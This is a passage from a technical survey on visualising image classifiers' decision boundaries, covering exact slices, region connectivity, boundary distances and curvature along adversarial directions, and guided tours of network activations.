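A pixel grid can miss a region that this method finds. If s runs from −10 to 10 in 200 steps, the grid columns are about 0.1 apart. A vertical strip of another class 0.02 wide has a 20% chance of containing a column, and a round spot 0.02 across has a 3% chance of containing a grid position. Halving the spacing in both directions quadruples the number of forward passes and can still miss smaller spots. Refining the grid only where neighbouring colours differ saves time but cannot find a spot that contains no grid position.

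The exact method is slow by comparison. SplineCam took 134 seconds to find 132,000 cells in a randomly initialised network with one layer of 1,000 units and about 8 million weights. It took about seven minutes to find 1,000 cells in VGG16, a convolutional network with 138 million weights. On a smaller version of VGG16, the time grew in proportion to the area of the slice. A user can steer with an ordinary grid and then run SplineCam on a small window where a thin region would matter.

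The number of cells also varies with the kind of network. On the same plane through MNIST's pixel space, a fully connected network with 44,860 weights had 318 cells, while a convolutional network with 39,780 weights had 8,814. The convolutional network's boundary therefore has more places where it can bend, although it need not bend at them.

The result is exact, up to rounding error, only for a single plane and only for networks whose operations are all piecewise linear. Standard vision transformers don't qualify because their attention layers multiply activations together and apply softmax inside the network. For sine and cosine functions, Humayun and colleagues trained with piecewise linear approximations. In their tests on VGG networks, they replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, with average pooling for simplicity, so those slices describe the modified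 networks. The theory covers both kinds of pooling.

The size and number of SplineCam's cells varied little between randomly oriented planes through the same image, so Humayun and colleagues suggest that one slice may be enough to characterise the cells. The distance to the decision boundary, however, differs greatly between a random plane and an adversarial one. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) shows a SplineCam slice through three training images and names slices with more than two dimensions as a direction for further work.

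### Impossible pixels, blended photographs and stretched axes

A plane through pixel space soon leaves the set of possible images. Most background pixels in an MNIST image are 0, so even a tiny step in a random direction makes about half of them negative. No image file could contain such an input, but the network still makes a prediction for it.

Clipping pixel values to the valid range keeps every input valid but bends the plane. Paiton and colleagues instead keep the plane flat and shade the part outside the valid range. In their distance measurements, they kept only boundary points with valid pixel values. This left as few as 40% of the sampled directions in some subspaces for the ordinarily trained network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. Shading is better for an interactive slice because the user can see the full boundary and how much of it lies within the valid range.

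In a plane through three photographs, every point in the triangle they form is a weighted average of the three, so its pixel values are valid. The triangle fills at most 35% of Somepalli and colleagues' picture, and points outside it may have invalid pixel values.

An image can have valid pixel values and still not look natural. A point halfway between a frog and an airplane looks like a double exposure, and the average of three unrelated photographs has only about 58% of their usual contrast. Such an input often has no correct label, so nobody can say whether the boundary there is in the right place. Somepalli and colleagues chose these planes partly because of mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels. They compared slices of networks trained with and without mixup and found only slight differences in the regions.

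Some blends have an obvious label. Humayun and colleagues took a plane through MNIST digits and computed points exactly on the boundary between 2 and 3. Some of the images at these points clearly looked like a 3, which suggests that the boundary ran too far into that digit's region. Showing the image under the cursor makes this check easy. Using directions from a generative model, which creates realistic images, can avoid many of the blends, but the pictures then also depend on that model.

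Axis scales can change the apparent shape of a boundary. In the three-photograph picture, α and β both run from −0.1 to 1.1, however far apart the images are. If v1 has length 10 and the perpendicular part of v2 has length 5, with m = 1, a square picture draws vertical distances at twice the scale of horizontal ones, so a circular boundary looks like an upright ellipse.

Curvature is even more sensitive to axis scaling. Near its lowest point, a gently curved boundary follows t = κs²/2, where κ is its curvature. If the program compresses the horizontal axis by a factor a, so that s = a·s', the curve on the screen is t = κa²s'²/2. Compressing the axis tenfold therefore makes the boundary look 100 times more curved. In their 2016 paper, Fawzi and colleagues drew slices with different ranges on the two axes, pointed this out to readers, and attributed the stronger bend in one slice to its narrower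 horizontal range. The safest default is to give both axes the same scale in pixel-space length and print that scale beside them.

### Regions that join outside the slice

Two areas of the same colour can look separate on a slice even though they belong to one connected region. Suppose a class fills a doughnut-shaped region whose tube has radius 0.5 and whose centre line is a circle of radius 2. A plane containing its axis cuts the region in two discs with centres 4 apart. The region connects the discs on either side of the plane, but the slice does not show this connection.

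If a path within an exact slice joins two points without leaving their colour, the same path joins them in the full space. A pixel grid makes this slightly less certain, since a thin strip of another class might run unseen between the grid positions. Regions that look separate on the slice may still connect outside it. The region count that Somepalli and colleagues used therefore measures only how many pieces appear on the plane, and a fragmented slice does not establish that the class itself is fragmented.

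Fawzi and colleagues tested the connections directly in their 2017 paper, using CaffeNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet. Given two images with the same predicted class, their algorithm checks sample points along the straight line between them. If any point falls outside the class, the algorithm takes the line's midpoint and, if needed, makes the smallest change that restores the class. It then repeats the procedure between that point and each endpoint.

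They tried 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings: two ordinary photographs, a photograph and an adversarially perturbed photograph from another class, and a photograph and adversarially perturbed random noise. The algorithm found a path every time. In one of their slices, a straight line between two photographs of the same predicted class crosses four other regions, but a slightly bent path avoids them all. Straight lines between two random photographs of a class stayed inside it about 80% of the time, but a random blend of five or more usually fell outside. The regions were connected but not convex, which is when slices show false islands.

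*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that decision regions must be connected in certain networks whose hidden layers are no wider than the input. For deep networks, the proof also requires an activation function that can take every real value, which ReLU cannot. Image networks usually have wider layers. For example, a first layer with 64 filters on a 32-by-32 color image can have 65,536 units, while the input has only 3,072 values. Such a network could have disconnected regions, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

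A slice may also show a hole, an area of one class completely surrounded by another. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) examined whether a surface could bend around such holes. They took four images with the same predicted class, joined them in a loop using the path method of Fawzi and colleagues, and tried to fill the loop with a surface that stayed inside the class.

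The first attempt blends the four images, which is the nearest equivalent to a slice through them, though the surface is usually curved because four images seldom lie on one plane. If any checked point has another class, the program divides the surface into four patches, moves new corner points back into the class where necessary, and tries again. It stops dividing a patch when all the checked points have the right class, or when the four corners have the right class and differ by at most about half a grey level per pixel.

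The program filled all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each of six ImageNet networks. The first blend worked unchanged for only 6.5% of loops on DenseNet-121 and 41.5% on Swin-T, a transformer. In the other cases, the blended surface contained points of another class, but a bent surface could avoid them.

To check that their method could fail, Swaminathan and Akgün also tried it on an artificial region with a known hole. The program correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level on their scale, but it missed holes of half that size or less. In untrained networks with random weights, it filled 877 of 1,520 loops, compared with all 2,000 in trained networks on CIFAR-100. The researchers had to adjust the untrained networks' scores to get a variety of predictions, so training was not the only difference.

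The results depend on sampled points and on a fixed resolution. When Swaminathan and Akgün checked two finished surfaces more densely, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong class, all in patches the program had accepted because they were small. The surfaces may also pass through unnatural images and invalid pixel values. So a class region can be connected in the space of all possible inputs even if every path between two of its photographs passes through images no camera would produce.

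## Measuring the boundary beyond the visible plane

A slice through a CIFAR-10 image shows only two of 3,072 perpendicular directions. The decision boundary may be much closer or farther away in the other directions, or bend differently. Paiton and colleagues therefore measured the boundary in up to 50 perpendicular directions around each image and used the measurements to choose which slices to draw.

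### A search for perpendicular directions

The program first looks for the shortest adversarial perturbation, δ_1. It then looks for the shortest class-changing perturbation perpendicular to δ_1, then for the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. To find the m-th perturbation for an input x of class i, it minimises

1/L(x + δ_m) + λ·|δ_m|

under three conditions:

1. At x + δ_m, some other class has a higher logit than class i.
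2. Every pixel value of x + δ_m lies between 0 and 1.
3. δ_m is perpendicular to every earlier perturbation.

L is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_i, where p_i is the softmax probability of the correct class. The first term therefore shrinks as the image moves deeper into a wrong class. The second term penalises the perturbation's length. A larger weight λ favours a shorter perturbation that ends nearer the boundary, and the program finds a suitable value of λ by binary search.

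For example, suppose the decision boundary consists of three flat walls at right angles to one another, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the input. A perfect search finds perturbations of length 1, 2 and 3. If there is only one wall, the search finds it and then fails, because the next step runs parallel to the wall and never reaches it. In a deep network, each length that a search finds is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary.

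The perturbations span a subspace, but locating the boundary along them does not determine its shape in between. Paiton and colleagues therefore sampled 100 random directions in each subspace and located the boundary along each by binary search. The search starts with one point inside the original class and one outside it, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the class changes. Ten repetitions narrow the interval to less than a thousandth of its original length. If the line crosses several boundaries, however, the search may find one that is not the nearest.

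The experiments used two image networks, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. The adversarial training used perturbations of length 0.5. For 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, the search found 50 perpendicular directions every time and then stopped.

### Close in ten directions

The accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for each direction can be converted into counts of images. The table shows for how many of the 100 images the search found a boundary within a given distance:

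| Distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, even the tenth direction usually reached the boundary within 0.25, a change too small to see. The distance to the boundary grew fastest over the first few directions. The changes became visible at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, but not within the first 50 for the ordinary one.

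After ordinary training, the distance to the boundary was similar in the ResNet-50 and the WideResNet. After adversarial training, the boundary was farther away in the WideResNet, but architecture affected the distance much less than the kind of training did.

### Could one flat boundary explain this?

Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance d from the input and has unit normal w. Along a unit vector e_i, the distance to it is d_i = d/|w·e_i|, assuming e_i points towards the boundary. The squared components of w along perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so

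Σ (d/d_i)² ≤ 1.

If the first direction follows the normal exactly, its term is 1. All the other terms must then be 0, so the boundary is infinitely far away in every other direction.

The table contradicts this for many images. For the ordinary network, the first distance is above 0.1 for 54 images and the tenth is within 0.25 for 89, so at least 43 images meet both conditions. The distances increase from one direction to the next, so for these images each of the nine later terms is more than (0.1/0.25)² = 0.16. If the first distance is the true d, the sum is at least 2.4.

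The boundary could still be flat if the true distance to the nearest point was less than 64% of the distance the search found. This is unlikely, because a gradient search should work best on a flat boundary, where it can find the normal directly. The adversarially trained network also fails the test. At least 21 of its images have a first distance above 1 and a tenth distance of at most 2, which gives a sum of at least 3.25.

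Several flat boundaries could explain some of the close directions. In a linear classifier with ten classes, at most nine flat boundaries surround each class, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) note in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that the normals to these boundaries span only nine dimensions. An accurate search would therefore find at most nine directions. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image, so the boundary between at least some pairs of classes probably bends or folds.

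The evidence that the boundary bends comes from the number of perpendicular directions in which it is close. Finding a close boundary somewhere in a subspace would be much weaker evidence. A random subspace usually contains a small part of the boundary normal, so an attack confined to that subspace can reach even a flat boundary. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) restricted attacks on an ImageNet network to a random selection of pixel values, and the success rate followed a formula that a simple linear model also produces.

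### Directions the sample leaves out

The search selects the 50 directions, out of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, because the decision boundary is close along them. A random change to the image has on average only 1.6% of its squared length in the subspace they span. The distances therefore describe the region where an attacker would look and are a poor guide to the effect of ordinary noise.

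The search also records only one sense of each direction. If the boundary lies 0.2 away along δ_1, it may be much farther along −δ_1. The 100 random directions cover both senses, but up to 60% of them dropped out for the ordinary network because their boundary points had invalid pixel values.

A boundary point can fall outside the valid pixel range because it is far from the image. Even a very close point can fall outside if the image has fully black or white pixels, since the smallest step may push one of them past the limit. Dropping the distant points makes the boundary look closer on average than it is, but the published fractions do not separate the two cases. Half of all directions point away from a flat boundary and never reach it, so the sampled distances alone could not rule out a flat boundary. The flat-boundary test above is safer because it uses only the perpendicular perturbations,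 all of which have valid pixel values.

MNIST makes the problem worse because most of its pixels are at or near the limits. In six-dimensional subspaces around MNIST digits, about 90% of the sampled boundary points for the ordinary network were invalid. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 perpendicular directions.

### Choosing a slice from the measurements

Paiton and colleagues look for uneven parts of the boundary by dividing the largest sampled distance to the boundary in a subspace by the length of the longest perturbation used to span that subspace. If the class filled a ball centred on the input, this ratio would be 1. If it filled a 50-dimensional cube, the farthest of 100 random directions would typically give a ratio between 3 and 4, although the corners are about seven times as far away as the walls. The ratios were consistently smaller for the adversarially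 trained network, so its boundary distance varied less across directions.

For each image they draw, they take the subspace with the largest ratio. The horizontal axis runs along that subspace's longest perturbation. The vertical axis comes from the step to the farthest sampled boundary point, after Gram-Schmidt removes its component along the horizontal axis.

The slice contains both boundary points at their true distances, but in a 50-dimensional subspace it leaves out 48 directions. Printing the average sampled distance beside the slice would therefore help a user judge whether a bulge in the boundary is typical.

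The average is fairly stable. For one image, ten new sets of 100 directions gave an overall mean distance of 0.0933 with a standard deviation of 0.0007. The farthest distance is harder to estimate and tends to rise with the number of samples. In 50 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in 10^15 lies within 30° of a given direction, so a sample of 100 can easily miss a narrow bulge or spike. Paiton and colleagues' conclusion that the boundary distance changes smoothly therefore applies to typical directions within the subspace.

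### Curvature in many directions

A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so a small circle bends sharply and a very large one is almost straight. The curvature of a decision boundary at a point depends on the direction. To measure it in a direction v along the boundary, one takes the slice through that point that contains v and the boundary normal. The boundary is a curve on this slice, and its curvature at the point is that of the circle that fits it best there.

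A boundary in p dimensions has p − 1 perpendicular directions along it, called principal directions. The curvatures in these directions, called principal curvatures, determine how the boundary bends in every other direction, and their average is the mean curvature. Suppose two of the principal curvatures are 4 and −2, so the boundary bends in opposite ways along those two directions. Halfway between them, the curvature is (4 − 2)/2 = 1. At about 55° from the first direction, the curvature is 0, and the boundary would look flat in a slice there even though it bends strongly in both principal directions.

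To compute all the curvatures at once, one uses the shape operator, a matrix that describes how the boundary normal tilts as one moves along the boundary. Let F = f_i − f_j be the difference between the logits of the correct class and the other class, ∇F its gradient, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. With n = ∇F/|∇F| and P = I − nn', where I is the identity matrix, the shape operator is

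S = −PHP/|∇F|.

The matrix P removes the part of a vector along the normal. The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of S for directions along the boundary. The eigenvalues of QSQ' describe the bending within an m-dimensional subspace, where the rows of Q are m perpendicular unit vectors that span it.

With this sign convention, curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the input, so that a sideways step reaches it sooner than it would reach a flat boundary, and negative where the boundary bends away. Paiton and colleagues describe positive curvature as bowing inward towards the input, which a reader could mistake for a bulge pointing at the input. A ball makes the sign clear. If class i fills a ball of radius R around a point c, we can use F(y) = R² − |y − c|². On the boundary, |∇F| = 2R and H = −2I, so every principal curvature is +1/R.

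At the boundary point nearest to the input, positive curvature cannot exceed 1/d, where d is the distance between them. If it did, some neighboring boundary points would be closer to the input. For d = 0.1, the limit is 10. Negative curvature has no such limit.

The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, whose second derivatives are zero, which is a problem for measuring curvature. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained separate networks with the exponential linear unit, or ELU, which leaves a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative input z with exp(z) − 1. The change had little effect on accuracy, but the curvatures and the main distance measurements come from different networks. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature for 50 images, with ten adversarial directions each.

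Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. Curvature was notably larger in the adversarial subspaces than in random ones, so the boundary tends to look flatter in a random slice than it is where attacks succeed. For the ordinary network, the mean curvature near the images tended to be negative, even within the adversarial subspaces.

This last result seems to conflict with the distances, but the curvature at the nearest boundary point does not determine how far away the boundary is in a perpendicular direction. If a class fills a ball of radius R and an input lies d inside its surface, a step perpendicular to the shortest perturbation reaches the surface after √(2Rd − d²), which is 2.5d when R is about 3.6d. If the boundary bent away from the input instead, the same step would never reach it. But curvature describes the boundary only around a single point, and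 the close points in other directions may lie on other folds or on boundaries with other classes. A negative average can also include some strongly positive directions.

### Earlier studies and a disputed formula

*Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) measured curvature at the boundary point nearest each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. In both of its convolutional networks, most principal curvatures were close to zero, while a few directions had strong curvature, with a bias towards negative values. Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network shows the same bias.

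The strongly curved directions were partly the same for different images. In the 2017 preprint of the study, Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions around 100 training images and combined them into a 200-dimensional subspace. They then measured how much of various vectors lay within it:

| Vector | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 64% of its length | 60% |
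| Random vector | 25% | 25% |
| Difference between two images | 10% | 9% |

The figure for random vectors matches the predicted √(200/3,072). The last row applies to slices through three photographs, because their axes are built from differences between images. These slices largely avoid the directions in which these networks' boundaries bend most, so they can easily make the boundary look too flat.

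Shared curved directions may also explain universal perturbations, each of which changes the predicted class of most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that they exist if the boundary curves positively in the same subspace around most images. If the nearest boundary is at distance 1 from every image, and the curvature is at least 0.25 throughout a shared subspace of 100 dimensions, then by their formula a perturbation of length about 3 in this subspace is enough to change the predicted class of 90% of images. The average curvature can still be negative, because thousands of other directions can be flat or negatively curved.

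Curvature signs are easy to misread when comparing studies. The 2017 preprint reports a negative average curvature for natural images in its text, but a positive one in the headings of its results table. The sign also reverses between an image and its adversarial version just across the boundary, because the same surface bends towards one side and away from the other. The preprint used this reversal to detect perturbed images.

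Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for principal curvature are wrong. They tested the formulas on spheres of known radius, where every curvature should be 1/r, and reported often large errors. One formula, from Poole and colleagues (2016), is PHP/|∇F|, which matches the one above except for its sign. But for a sphere in n dimensions, it gives the correct value of 1/r in all n − 1 directions along the surface. It also gives zero in the normal direction, which does not lie along the surface.

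The test averages the error over all n values, so this extra zero contributes 1/(nr). That accounts for the whole reported error in all nine combinations of dimension and radius, including the 0.5 reported for a circle of radius 1. Leaving out the value for the normal gives the right answer, and Fawzi and colleagues define principal curvatures as only the nonzero eigenvalues.

The other disputed formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, uses P = I − ∇F∇F' without scaling the gradient to length 1. On the circle, this printed version still gives the correct curvature of 1 along the boundary, but it gives 9 for the normal. The average error should therefore be 4, but Paiton and colleagues' table shows 24. On less regular boundaries, the missing scaling could also distort the other values, so it matters whether the original programs included the scaling. The sphere test does not show that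 the original programs gave wrong curvatures along the boundary, and Paiton and colleagues' own derivation contains the same expression for those directions, up to sign.

### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in Paiton and colleagues' measurements, particularly close to the images. The difference was smaller in random subspaces than in adversarial ones, so a user comparing two networks on random slices could miss much of it. A smaller test on the WideResNet, with ten images and eight directions per image, gave largely consistent results.

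Training also affected which classes lay nearby. Paiton and colleagues recorded the class that each perturbation led to and calculated the entropy of the results, which is 0 if every perturbation leads to the same class and rises as the perturbations spread more evenly across classes. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten original classes, all but birds and ships, and the average rose from 1.52 to 1.70. In the WideResNet, entropy rose for only six classes, and the average rose from 1.59 to 1.66.

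This comparison fixes the number of directions but lets the distance vary. The search has to go several times as far in an adversarially trained network, and may find more classes for that reason alone. Counting the classes within a fixed distance would separate the effect of distance from any effect of training.

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, had earlier measured distances to the decision boundary in random directions. They used 1,000 perpendicular directions around each CIFAR-10 image. For MNIST, they used 784 perpendicular directions and their opposites, enough to span the input space. Along each direction, they tested the network at regular steps until the predicted class changed.

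On CIFAR-10 each step was about 0.43 long on the scale used here, which is more than the distance to the nearest boundary for most images in Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network. Steps this long are adequate for typical random directions, where the boundary is much farther away, but they can jump over a thin region of another class. The slowest measurements took around 70 seconds per image, so an interactive program would have to compute them in advance.

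He and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the boundary farther from CIFAR-10 images but closer to MNIST digits. Paiton and colleagues found that, in adversarial directions, it moved the boundary farther from the images in both datasets. After adversarial training, about 70% of MNIST digits could be moved a distance of 2 in the first of these directions without changing the predicted class, compared with 2% after ordinary training.

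The two studies used different networks. Paiton and colleagues also object that He and colleagues clip pixel values to the valid range before testing each image, which changes the search directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated this step on 100 MNIST digits, none of the directions meant to be perpendicular remained exactly so, and most angles were well below 90°. The same objection applies to a 2017 study by Tramèr and colleagues, which found several perpendicular adversarial directions. *Feedback Learning for Improving the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) describes these directions as spanning a single connected region of misclassified points.

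Even without clipping, both MNIST results could be right. Training can move the boundary away in the direction where it was closest while bringing it nearer in most others. The same two networks could then rank in opposite orders on an adversarial slice and a random slice.

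## Touring a network's activations

In a network's last hidden layer, each logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so the decision boundary is flat. A linear projection of that layer can show the boundary exactly, without the overlap that obscures it in projections of pixel space, where it is curved. The boundary is also curved in earlier layers, so a tour of them lacks this advantage.

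### Three classes fit on a screen

Let h be an input's activations in the last hidden layer. The boundary between classes i and j has the normal w_i − w_j. Projecting h onto this normal, scaled to length 1, and adding the constant (b_i − b_j)/|w_i − w_j| gives

(f_i − f_j)/|w_i − w_j|.

This number is positive if class i scores higher and negative if class j does. Its size is the distance from h to the boundary in activation space. One dimension therefore preserves which side of the boundary every input is on and how far away it is, however many units the layer has.

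A two-dimensional projection can show the decision boundaries between three classes edge-on. The boundaries have normals w_1 − w_2, w_1 − w_3 and w_2 − w_3. The third normal is the second minus the first, so it lies in the plane spanned by the first two. Applying Gram-Schmidt to the first two normals gives a basis for the projection.

For example, suppose the last hidden layer has four units and the logits are

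f_1 = h_1 + h_4, f_2 = h_2 + h_4, f_3 = 1 + h_4.

A projection onto h_1 and h_2 shows everything that determines the prediction, because h_3 affects no logit and h_4 raises all three equally. The three boundaries are parts of the lines h_1 = h_2, h_1 = 1 and h_2 = 1, and they meet at (1, 1). An input with activations (3, 1.5, 6, 7) has logits of 10, 8.5 and 8, so the network predicts class 1. Its distance from the boundary with class 2 is 1.5/√2, or about 1.06, both on the screen and in the full space.

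With K classes, the differences w_1 − w_2 through w_1 − w_K span at most K − 1 dimensions, and every other normal is a difference of two of these. Ten classes therefore need at most nine dimensions, even if the layer has 512 units. A tour still shows only two dimensions at a time, but it has far less to cover than in pixel space. In nine dimensions, about one random plane in 128 lies within 30° of a given boundary normal.

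A user can also step through the classes three at a time. Ten classes give 120 such views, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 166 million, so the user has to know which classes to compare. An input that the network assigns to a fourth class still lands in the region of one of the three classes shown, so the user could mistake its class. Colouring the points by predicted class, or hiding those from other classes, prevents this.

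### Dragging the class axes

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020), in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, toured small image networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes). They mostly looked at the softmax layer, whose ten coordinates are the class probabilities. The user can leave the tour running or drag the handle of any class.

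The handles are easy to interpret here. An input with a probability of 1 for a class lands on that class's handle. Any other input lands at the average of the handles, weighted by its probabilities, so an input with a probability of 0.5 for sandal and 0.5 for sneaker lands midway between those two handles.

The basis does not depend on the data, so the view can stay fixed while the network trains, and any movement on the screen comes from a change in the probabilities. Over 99 recorded epochs, an MNIST network learned eight of the digits early, but recognised 1 only from epoch 14 and 7 only from epoch 21. In the tour, the points for each of these two digits moved to their corner almost at once. These changes were hard to spot in t-SNE or UMAP maps, where all the points moved between epochs.

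A plot of the loss for each digit also showed the two late jumps, so someone who already suspected a difference between digits would not have needed the tour. The results come from one small network, which might learn the digits in a different order in another training run.

In the CIFAR-10 network, most training images settled in the corners of their classes, while test images kept moving back and forth. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger took this as a sign of overfitting. In the MNIST network, training and test images followed similar paths, and the classes settled after about 50 epochs.

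"Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour" drags three handles into a triangle to show how a network confuses similar items in Fashion-MNIST. With sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, most uncertain images lay near the edges of the triangle, so the network usually confused only two kinds of shoe at a time. Many images fell between sandals and sneakers or between sneakers and ankle boots, but few fell between sandals and ankle boots. With pullovers, coats and shirts, images also filled the middle of the triangle, which indicates that the network gave all three classes substantial probabilities for those images.

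The middle of such a triangle can mislead when there are more than three classes. Suppose the three handles are at (0.82, 0), (−0.41, 0.71) and (−0.41, −0.71). These use up the full length of both columns of the basis, so the other seven handles must be at (0, 0). An image with a probability of one third for each of the three classes then lands at (0, 0), as does one that the network confidently labels as trousers. To find real three-way confusions, a program can hide images for which the three probabilities have a low total.

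### Eighty-nine eights that became zeros

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger also used a tour to follow an adversarial attack. They altered 89 images of the digit 8 step by step until the network classified them all as 0. They used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction helps the attack. In the softmax layer, the points moved from the corner for 8 to the corner for 0, so the network seemed to classify them as confidently as real zeros. Some points passed close to the centre on the way, and their images tended to be noisier.

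In the view of the logits, the altered eights instead stopped near the boundary between the two classes and formed a plane separate from the real zeros. Both views showed the same images in the same network, and they differed because softmax changes distances.

If only two classes matter and the first leads by a logit gap g, softmax gives it a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−g)). The table shows where such an input lands on an edge 400 pixels long between the two corners:

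| Logit gap g | Probability | Distance from the corner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 200 pixels |
| 2 | 0.88 | 48 pixels |
| 5 | 0.993 | 2.7 pixels |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.02 pixels |

Suppose a network classifies both an altered eight and a real zero as zero. The logit for zero exceeds the next-highest logit by 5 for the altered eight and by 15 for the real zero. In the softmax view, both points are within three pixels of the corner for zero. In the logit view, the real zero is three times as far from the boundary. Softmax magnifies differences near the boundary and compresses those far from it, so the softmax view is useful for finding confusions but makes confident predictions hard to compare.

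Plotting logits also introduces distortions. Adding the same number to all of an input's logits moves its point without changing any probability, so a program should first subtract each input's mean logit from its logits. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles every difference between logits without changing the predicted class, so these differences are not directly comparable between two networks.

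The altered eights were separate from real zeros in one small network under one attack. An attack designed to produce a large logit gap might push altered images farther from the boundary, so their position is not a reliable way to recognise them.

### A network with two hidden units

In rare cases, a projection of the input space can also show the whole boundary. In *Neural networks and deep learning*, a chapter of an online book, Cook and Laa trained a network on the penguin data from earlier sections. The network takes four measurements, passes them through two hidden ReLU units, and produces probabilities for three species. It has 19 parameters, ten for the hidden units and nine for the outputs. It classified 107 of 112 test penguins correctly (95.5%).

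Cook and Laa made the weights of the two hidden units orthonormal and projected the penguins' measurements onto the plane those weights span. The network uses the measurements only through two weighted sums, so any two penguins that project to the same point get the same prediction.

In this view, the three species were mostly separate, but there was no wide gap between the Gentoo penguins and the others. Cook and Laa knew from earlier exploration that the four-dimensional data contain such a gap, so the network did not capture it. This was hard to see from the accuracy, because only two of the five errors involved Gentoo penguins.

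The weights suggest that this is because the network makes little use of bill depth, the main variable for separating Gentoo penguins. Bill depth's handle is only 0.27 long in the orthonormal basis, while those of bill length and body mass are about 0.97 long.

The ReLU units also discard information. If both weighted sums are negative, both units output zero, and the probabilities depend only on the output layer's constants. With the printed values, every such penguin gets a probability of 46% for Adelie, 42% for Gentoo and 12% for Chinstrap. This fits Cook and Laa's triangular plot of the probabilities, where the Adelie and Gentoo clusters lie partway towards each other's corners.

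Cook and Laa suggest training the network again from different random weights, since another run may find the gap. The example works because they already knew about the gap. Someone with an unfamiliar dataset would have to tour the data first and then compare what they found with the network's activations.

The second example in the chapter is a Fashion-MNIST network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Cook and Laa toured the first five principal components of the pixels and of the hidden activations. The classes formed tighter clusters in the activations, and bags stood apart from the other classes. But the data looked less tidy in the tour than in the plot of the first two components, because some classes varied a lot in the other three.

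Principal component analysis chooses directions by how much the data vary along them, without regard to the network's decisions. Because this is the last hidden layer, the nine dimensions spanned by the differences between the classes' output weights would have shown all the boundaries.

They also toured the class probabilities in nine dimensions, which is enough because the ten probabilities add up to 1. Uncertain images often lay along the edges between two corners, and some lay on the triangle between pullovers, shirts and coats. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger had also found this three-way confusion.

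However, in the chapter's error table, only 3,763 of the 10,000 test images (38%) are classified correctly. The network labelled 941 of 1,000 trousers as dresses and 902 of 1,000 sandals as sneakers. Cook and Laa describe the model as good, so the saved network or its predictions may not be the ones they intended. They mention, when discussing the penguin network, that saved models seem to behave differently on different machines. The tour accurately shows whatever produced those probabilities, but it is weak evidence about which clothes a well-trained network confuses.

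### From one layer to the next

A user may also want to follow the inputs through the network. The coordinates of successive layers have no natural correspondence, so interpolating directly between them can create meaningless movement. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger give the example of a layer that negates two activations, turning each point x into −x. Direct interpolation collapses all the data to a single dot at the origin halfway through the animation. This collapse is meaningless because negating both coordinates only rotates the picture by 180°, and a tour already rotates the data.

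The singular value decomposition removes such movement. A linear layer turns activations x into xW, and its weight matrix can be written as W = UΣV', where U and V are rotations (possibly with reflections) and Σ only scales the coordinates. The program displays xU before the layer and xUΣ after it, so the user sees the data stretch or shrink along fixed axes, without the rotation. In the example, Σ leaves every length unchanged, so nothing moves.

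After aligning the layers of their Fashion-MNIST network this way, they traced the separation of shoes from other clothes in the softmax layer back to layer 5.

They consider rotations less important than scaling and nonlinearity, but a rotation can determine what the next nonlinear step does. If the two activations in the example are positive, the negation makes both negative, and a ReLU that follows sets them to zero for every input. The aligned view hides this rotation, so it shows no change during the linear step and then a sudden collapse. A user therefore also needs the original coordinates to understand a ReLU step.

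### Class-specific directions

In *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, Hoyt and Owen (2021) toured the intermediate layers of two larger networks, a 15-layer VGG network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for Fashion-MNIST. Training of the ResNet-50 started from weights learned on ImageNet.

For each class k, they computed a vector θ_k as follows:

1. Collect the activations of all images in class k at the chosen layer.
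2. Subtract their mean.
3. Find the first principal component.
4. Choose its sign so that the class mean lies farther along it than the mean of all images.

These vectors are generally not perpendicular. If θ_car and θ_truck have a dot product of 0.8, a plot that uses them as perpendicular axes places the point one unit along θ_car at (1, 0.8), which makes the two classes look more alike than they are. For the tours, Hoyt and Owen therefore computed an orthonormal basis of the space that all ten vectors span and rotated the activations within that space.

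A tour with random targets in this space showed ten elongated groups pointing away from a common core, but the relations between the groups were hard to see. Planned tours worked better. One moved through four pairs of classes (plane and truck, car and truck, car and ship, and plane and ship), with each target showing the two classes along their own directions.

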